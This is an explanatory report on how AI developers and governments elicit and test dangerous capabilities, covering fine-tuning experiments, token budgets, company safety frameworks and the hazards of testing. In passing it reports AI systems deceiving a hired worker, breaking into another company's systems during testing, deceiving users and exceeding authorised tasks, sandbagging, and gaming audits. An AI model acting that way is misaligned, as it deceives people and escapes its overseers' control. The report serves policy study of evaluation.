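The hacking training added very little. The model's score on the professional exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and neither the trained model nor o3 could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Other elicitation methods raised scores by at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries at each professional exercise to solve 75 per cent of them. They thought this feasible for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but likely to deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

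According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company also found that, on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

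The comparison with o3 is only as sound as OpenAI's earlier judgement about o3. METR (2025), which reviewed the experiments before the release, noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The judgement therefore depended heavily on the fourth test, which covered laboratory protocols. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to them.

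METR's review improved the experiment. METR made 17 recommendations, and by OpenAI's count the company adopted nine. For example, OpenAI added training data that more closely resembled the protocol test, and reran every model on a corrected version of the test after finding that an earlier version inflated scores. But OpenAI had limited the reviewers to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required the company's approval before publication. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the one imagined in the experiment. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases its own version for others to build on.

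Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably understated what those models could do. This would make gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, which is the safer error. They were more concerned that comparing each release with the last could let a series of small steps carry open-weight models past a dangerous level without any one release standing out. The baseline is moving, as AISI reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

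Even this "worst case" was a lower bound. The experimenters acknowledged that they had used limited training data and simple agent software, and that other researchers had raised hacking scores with software that divides a task among several agents.

### Hacking scores and the computing budget

More computing time barely improved gpt-oss's results. In biology, taking the most common answer from many copies of the model brought no improvement. Soon afterwards, hacking tests on newer models gave a very different result.

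To keep costs down, evaluators usually cap how much an agent may do on each task, often by limiting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular raised the cap and tested models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. The newer models benefited from caps 10 to 50 times higher than usual, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

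Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If a company had set its threshold at 20 per cent, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, but a test that stopped at 2 million would measure a success rate only a quarter as high as the threshold.

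McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the pattern held outside hacking. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same software and budgets on five benchmarks in software engineering, maths, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task ten times, five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right and five times without. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part so that the agent could continue. McFadyen and colleagues then compared the results with AISI's data on 71 hacking exercises and one large simulated network.

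Larger budgets helped considerably in hacking, advanced maths, command-line work and difficult academic questions. They helped much less on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, suggests that extra computing time helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. That would also explain why voting did not help gpt-oss in biology, where a model answering written questions cannot check its answers by experiment. If so, capping the budget understates hacking ability more than biological ability, and developers should not use the same elicitation factor for both.

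The cap also affects which tasks a model fails. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled person. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine a model's time horizon. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

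For the best recent models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated time horizon on AISI's hacking exercises from about 2 hours to 14, a factor of 7 from computing budget alone. AISI used the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50 per cent. Replacing the assumed factor of 2 in the earlier worked example with 7 raises the adjusted result from 6.7 hours to about 23.5, far above the 10-hour threshold. The example was not specifically about hacking, and a company that already tests with large budgets would need a smaller factor, but a factor of 2 would have been far too small for anyone relying on AISI's older setting.

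The token budget also affects forecasts. AISI had estimated from capped tests that time horizons in hacking were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same correction applied to the earlier estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. A developer that uses a capped test therefore underestimates both current ability and how much it will grow before the next test.

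In most cases, cost doesn't justify a low token cap. AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. Five attempts per task are enough to reveal a trend across many tasks, but not to measure the success rate on any single task accurately. After five failures, the true success rate on a task could still be as high as 45 per cent. Testing also becomes more expensive as models improve. AISI reports that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens, and it is looking for ways to predict such results from cheaper runs.

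McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish the full curve of scores against computing budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, readers know the score is a lower bound. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it shows only that more computing time would not help with the tools and software used. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any benchmark and did not try to get the most out of each model.

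### Old models and weak set-ups in published research

Policymakers who run no tests themselves often rely on academic papers, where the understatement can be larger. *Frontier Lag* found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. It used a language model to extract the details and checked a sample by hand. For each paper, it compared the best model tested with the best one available at the time, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI.

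The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a more expensive type of model that Anthropic released nine months later. This lag was growing by about 4 points a year. Among papers from 2025, 9 per cent had tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, the model used in the first version of ChatGPT in 2022.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18 per cent of the papers with readable full text gave a testing date, so for most papers the auditors assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions about the delay gave medians from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median was 3.5 points.

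This compares different models, so it is not an elicitation gap. The auditors could mostly establish only how little the papers disclosed about elicitation. Of the papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21 per cent specified in the full text whether it was on. Of those that tested a model capable of using tools, about 6 per cent specified whether it had them. Yet the auditors estimate that 52.5 per cent of all abstracts stated their conclusions about AI in general, and such claims became more common each year. A reader of one of these abstracts could easily mistake an old model's failure without tools for a limit of current AI.

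The auditors had also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but they found no such difference. They did not repeat any of the evaluations, so it is unknown how many conclusions would change with a current model and better elicitation.

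## Policy documents and release decisions

Better elicitation makes a release safer only if the company acts on the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules about when they must act, and governments have begun to attach legal consequences to such rules. Early versions of the companies' rules tied particular test results to particular safeguards, but newer versions rely more on written arguments that a company's own executives approve, partly because models have become too capable for the tests.

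### The companies' current rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known kind of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new weapon. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The last covers the automation of research, for now only AI research, and no threshold covers hacking.

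For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. At the lower weapons threshold, it promises to keep its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include security against theft of the model's parameters and filters that block dangerous answers. For automated research, it recommends that developers be able to stop even teams backed by leading states from stealing or misusing a model, but it does not promise to achieve this alone.

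Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened. It still promises to meet the stricter standard, and to delay development if necessary, when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

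OpenAI judged its 2026 models under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which it began rewriting in August. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat. In AI self-improvement, for example, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model can qualify as Critical by letting the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

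OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model rated High, and while it is still developing one rated Critical. But in 2025 it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that these safeguards were undefined and that OpenAI gave little detail about its capability tests.

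Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company writes a safety case before releasing it. For some AI research levels, it also writes one before large-scale internal use.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
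| Elicitation | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no set method | Tests meant to measure a model's full capability, and a cautious upper estimate if sandbagging cannot be overcome | Tests with the software and tools that people are likely to add to the model |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group and with oversight from a board committee | Internal governance councils |
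| After a threshold is crossed | Planned safeguards, and a public analysis of the remaining risk | Safeguards before release if High, and during development if Critical | A safety case before release |

None of the three policies commits its company to a specific amount of elicitation. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that some of its tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers. It judged that the tests were unlikely to have greatly understated the models' abilities. At the time, the policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Davidson and colleagues' estimates imply that leaving out step-by-step reasoning alone could use up that whole margin on many benchmarks.

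Anthropic and OpenAI also allow competitors' actions to affect their release decisions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models pose the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve as well. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI's own safeguards must stay more protective.

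These rules also depend on the staff who carry them out. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### How one threshold changed

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, testers could check directly whether a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research, using tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 the company split the threshold in two so that it could attach different safeguards to each. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It reached the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities.

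In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If a model crossed this level, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 without declaring that the model had crossed the level.

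Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the whole scheme. The new threshold concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found this ambiguous because it could mean doubling either the pace of progress or each researcher's productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress, which is much harder to double.

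Under Anthropic's current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The baseline is the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

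This definition is closer to the danger Anthropic fears, but it is harder to test in advance. A company can give a model a set of research tasks before releasing it, whereas a change in the pace of progress may not be clear until months later. The new threshold is much higher than the earlier one, the automation of entry-level work, and Anthropic adopted it just as its models were approaching the lower threshold. The sabotage threshold and the regular risk reports replace part of what the lower threshold did. Anthropic says adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

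Anthropic applied the new definition in its 186-page August 2026 Risk Report. It kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart, so the company relied more on observations of its own work. Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, and that research was moving significantly faster, though the company did not believe its speed had doubled.

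METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark progress had sped up 1.9-fold, which is close to a doubling. However, benchmark gains may not match overall progress, and the estimate does not by itself show how much of the speed-up came from automation. Because the margin is narrow, the choice of baseline could determine whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

Outside reviewers can check such a judgement only if Anthropic lets them see the evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the February 2026 report, Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. But the policy requires outside review only when Anthropic itself has concluded that a model crosses the automated-research threshold and has also cut important information from the public report. Since April, the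 Trust has been able to request a review at other times.

Critics of the company have still found the reports useful. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of them at first but came to think they reveal a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Outsiders now learn more about the company's reasoning than they did under the earlier policy, but the rules they can hold it to are less fixed.

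### What governments require

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating how companies test. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. In most cases they must also use independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

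California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the choice of tests and thresholds to the companies. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally, and must summarise the results when they release a new model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test, so the law may give companies a reason to write vaguely.

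California's lawmakers accepted this freedom to learn more before setting stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that regulating early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. Companies therefore design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, without which officials would have to take much of the companies' evidence on trust.

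The federal government's scheme is voluntary and covers only hacking. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House had completed it by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to measure the offensive abilities of leading models before their wider release. The government cannot compel companies to take part, and a company that releases a model after a worrying result breaks no rule of the scheme.

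Legal duties have already changed what companies write. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the European and Californian requirements. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and hacking, and OpenAI uses the laws' computing-power thresholds to determine which models it applies to. OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own decisions, and the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

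### Decisions driven by capability

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that it could. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the release of a model if it was far enough below the threshold or if the stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic chose to add the safeguards and continue testing. This was a reasonable way to handle the doubt, because a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

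A week before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which it was about to have to meet for the first time. The standard had already excluded theft by the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet.

The safeguards also had a gap that nobody noticed for almost a year. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its weapons filters on about 133 million chats by its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the earlier risk had been higher than it had thought. The decision about Opus 4 had relied on the filters to compensate for uncertainty about the model's abilities, but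 the filters did not cover these chats, and no capability test could have revealed that.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to a limited group of partners to use for defence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require this, since it has no threshold for hacking. A revision that took effect a few days earlier had made explicit that Anthropic may pause or hold back in circumstances the policy does not cover. The decision is evidence that a company will sometimes act on a dangerous capability without a threshold, but also that the policy had left out one of the first dangers serious enough to stop a general release.

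OpenAI's framework covers hacking, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Read strictly, the April 2025 rule would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, but smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, and announced four days later that Astra was Critical.

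This followed the rule only if those requirements counted as the missing Critical standard, which OpenAI defined as it went along. By September it had decided that safeguards for such a model must cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It gave some evidence that they worked. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also relied on filters, monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities. It acknowledged that these measures would sometimes block legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems.

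### Decisions driven by alignment tests

Later the same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason: the model, which it had planned to release in October, fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier despite its Critical hacking ability, so a high capability score alone would not have kept GPT-6.1 back. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

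OpenAI's April 2025 framework set thresholds for capabilities but not for alignment, which was among the safeguards that a sufficiently capable model needed. Dangerous capabilities and poor alignment also call for different responses. If a model knows too much about weapons, a company can filter its answers and restrict who uses it. Those measures do less about a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions while doing ordinary work. Monitoring can catch some of this behaviour, but OpenAI writes that it cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable. If monitoring is not enough, the company may have to train the model differently.

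OpenAI has since moved such checks earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the news about GPT-6.1 broke, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Under its November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, researchers contain a model in a sandbox during training, test its alignment and monitor it closely before and during internal use, and add protection against misuse when they release it. OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

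Anthropic has also come to treat alignment as a larger part of the risk. In an August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that is more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which removes the risk of misuse by customers, but a model that staff use heavily can still do harm inside the company. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is aimed mainly at systems used in this way. The company can argue that a weak model lacks the ability to commit serious sabotage unnoticed, but for stronger models it will probably also need evidence about their propensity for sabotage.

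### Independent scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

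Copying one another's best practices would help companies least with risk analysis, the part of the assessment that includes setting thresholds. The best practices combined scored only 39 per cent there. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. A company that writes a threshold in such terms remains free to decide afterwards whether a model has crossed it.

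By contrast, the best governance practices combined scored 75 per cent while the median company scored 20, probably because other industries have long had methods that AI companies could adopt. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a chief risk officer.

SaferAI's assessors found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. They also warned that companies which measure their risk against competitors' could lower standards together. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite, in which the company moved further in that direction but explained why in detail. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Anthropic did less when its weapons filters were off.

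SaferAI also found that companies seldom tie their elicitation effort to what attackers would do, so a promise to bring out a model's full abilities may not specify which attacker the testers are meant to match. The European code requires signatories to match the skill of likely attackers, but each company has to decide who those attackers are and show that its testers are as skilled.

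## Arguments about the dangers of testing

Testers who match the skill of likely attackers do much of what an attacker would do. Critics argue that some tests therefore create more danger than they reveal, while defenders reply that releasing a model without knowing what it can do is worse. Who is right about a given test depends largely on whether the danger would exist without the test.

### How a test can do harm

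The most direct harm comes from a tested system acting on the outside world. ARC Evals had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, as part of a test. The stakes were small, but Shevlane and colleagues list the case among the hazards of testing and warn that a badly run test of self-replication could end with the model spreading copies of itself. OpenAI's models did more serious damage in 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

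A test can also produce something dangerous. Hacking tests produce working attack code, and in 2022 researchers examining how someone might misuse a drug-design model produced a list of thousands of toxic molecules. Sometimes the dangerous product is a model, such as the version of gpt-oss-120b that Wallace and colleagues trained for biology. Anyone who stole that version would have benefited from the training without having to do it themselves.

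Test results can help misusers even if nothing escapes. Shevlane and colleagues recall a saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A report that a model had found a new route to a weapon might likewise persuade a government to fund a weapons programme, even if the report left out the route. Test questions and the testers' prompts are more directly useful to a misuser, and the prompts may work on similar models.

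Eliciting an ability can also improve or spread it. The software that made GPT-4 Turbo much more successful at exploiting one type of flaw was also a better hacking tool for anyone who had it. This kind of harm can happen without a leak, because a developer can build a successful technique into its next product. A contributor to the online discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* worries that people building an AI researcher can use benchmarks of AI research to find where to improve it.

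Shevlane and colleagues also describe two slower harms. If developers share test results before releasing a model, a company that learns it is falling behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. And if developers train their models to pass the tests, whether by accident or to fool an auditor, the tests stop measuring risk. They compare deliberate deception of this kind to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company designed cars to cut their emissions during official tests.

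### The comparison with gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, biologists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and other countermeasures, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, rejects that justification, saying that the research "does not protect us from pandemics" and could cause a pandemic by accident (Reason, 2025).

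The case against the research is that the altered pathogen might never have arisen in nature. The experimenters create a danger as soon as they succeed, in return for knowledge that may never be useful. If the pathogen escapes, most of the victims will be people who never agreed to the experiment. Better containment makes an escape less likely but cannot rule it out.

Much of this applies to a team that trains a model to be as good as possible at designing pathogens. The team has deliberately created a hazard that would harm outsiders if it got out. In some ways the model is harder to contain than a virus, because a thief can copy it without removing anything from the building, and nobody can recall the copies. The testers have also removed the refusals that would have protected the public from an ordinary release.

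The American government has largely accepted this argument for research on pathogens. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that seek, or substantially risk, any of seven outcomes if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review proposals that might lead to such an outcome. Researchers who find that their work may meet this definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance.

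The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work. Even some supporters of tighter oversight dislike the wording of the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks it could be too lenient or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Forty projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A ban on "dangerous" AI tests would face the same difficulty, because a definition broad enough to cover the worst experiments would probably also cover many that do little harm.

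The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use a model to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". It applies once researchers plan to make a dangerous agent that a model has designed. Testing a language model by asking it questions is therefore outside the ban, but a federally funded laboratory test of a model's pathogen design could fall within it. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with an outright ban.

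Shevlane and colleagues themselves consider some tests arguably comparable to gain-of-function research, especially if the model is highly capable and general-purpose. These are tests in which producing the dangerous ability would be a research contribution in its own right, as opposed to fine-tuning an existing model with standard methods. Such tests, they say, may require very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

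The comparison is weakest for a model that is about to be released. The ability is already in the model and customers will soon be able to look for it, so asking the model difficult questions before release adds almost no danger.

The more testers change a model, the more danger they add. If they remove its refusals, they create a model that a customer could get only by jailbreaking it or stealing the parameters. If they also train it on dangerous material, the added danger depends on whether outsiders could do the same. Once a company releases a model's weights, any group with enough skill and money can, so the testers have produced early what others could produce later. But if OpenAI had cancelled the release of gpt-oss-120b after its experiments, the version it had trained on biology would have been a hazard that no outsider could have created without stealing the original model.

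In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) points out that virology is regulated at the institutional, local, federal and sometimes international level. AI companies still set most of the safety rules for their own tests. If training a dangerous model resembles altering a dangerous virus, there seems to be little reason to require outside approval only for virologists.

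### When untested release is worse

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test more when in doubt, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary assessment. Users will find some of the capabilities that testers miss. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people put the request in an unusual code. Nobody discovered this until after the model was released.

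A rough inequality shows when the reply works. Suppose the developer will release the model without extra safeguards unless a test gives it a reason not to. The test is worth its risk if

q × d × a × H > t × L

Here q is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, d is the chance that the test would detect it, and a is the chance that the developer would then prevent the harm. H is the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. t is the chance that the test causes an accident, and L is the harm the accident would do.

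Suppose q is 10 per cent, d is 50 per cent and a is 80 per cent. The left side is then 4 per cent of H. If an accident would be as bad as an unguarded release, the test is worth running if the chance of an accident is below 4 per cent. But if the developer would act on only one worrying result in ten, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent. Testing is therefore harder to justify when nothing obliges a company to act on the result, as under the American government's voluntary scheme for hacking tests.

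The inequality leaves out false reassurance, which Shevlane and colleagues list among the limitations of testing. A weak test that finds nothing can do harm even without an escape, because the developer may drop safeguards it would otherwise have used.

The reply also assumes that the model might be released. Researchers who build a dangerous model purely for study cannot justify building it by pointing to the risk of releasing it untested. They need some other benefit, such as learning how to detect similar models. A company that keeps a model for its own staff still has a reason to test it, because the model can do harm inside the company and testing may provide the only warning.

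Even when a release is planned, the developer may have a safer way to decide. A harmless substitute task may provide enough information, or the developer can skip the most hazardous test and assume the worst, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Assuming the worst has a serious drawback for the developer of an open-weight model, since the cautious choice may be to withhold the model altogether.

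How far elicitation should go depends on the kind of danger being tested. Once testers studying misuse have elicited what a realistic attacker could, going further adds danger and reveals little about that risk. Testers have a reason to continue if they are worried that a model will act against its developer's wishes. The comparison with gain-of-function research is most serious in this case, because testers may be producing abilities that nobody has seen before in a system that might try to use them itself.

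### Who gets to see the results

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests of AI systems. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create an information hazard or draw attention to a way of causing harm.

| Who sees it | What they see |
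|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings and limitations, with a harmless example question |
| Trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies | Detailed threat scenarios, full test methods, detailed analysis and a general account of elicitation |
| The developer, testers and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private question sets |

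How much detail a developer publishes can depend on the result. Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability. Outsiders then have more reason to check the claim, and if it is true, the details are less dangerous. When a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. One drawback is that readers may correctly guess the result when a report is much thinner than usual.

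Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but not enough agreed for the methods to go on the public list. The Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation or general principles such as the use of tools, and sharing the details only among trusted groups.

Song and colleagues suggest a similar division. A company or country may benefit from warning others, even competitors, that a new system poses a global risk of misuse. But methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". The two are difficult to separate in practice, because a thorough test includes an attempt to elicit more dangerous capabilities.

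Shevlane and colleagues also wanted to limit what rival developers learn from each other. Under one policy they sketch, developers would report important alignment problems promptly, but would report dangerous capabilities only when a model passed a high threshold, and would withhold further detail until release. This would warn competitors without regularly showing them how far ahead the other company was.

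Private question sets prevent developers from training on the answers and keep hazardous material away from people who would misuse it. Song and colleagues favour "double-blind" testing, in which outside testers cannot directly access a model's parameters and the developer cannot know exactly which tests they run. They say that secure ways to do this are known to be possible but that much of the engineering remains to be done. Keeping questions private also means that few people can notice a bad one.

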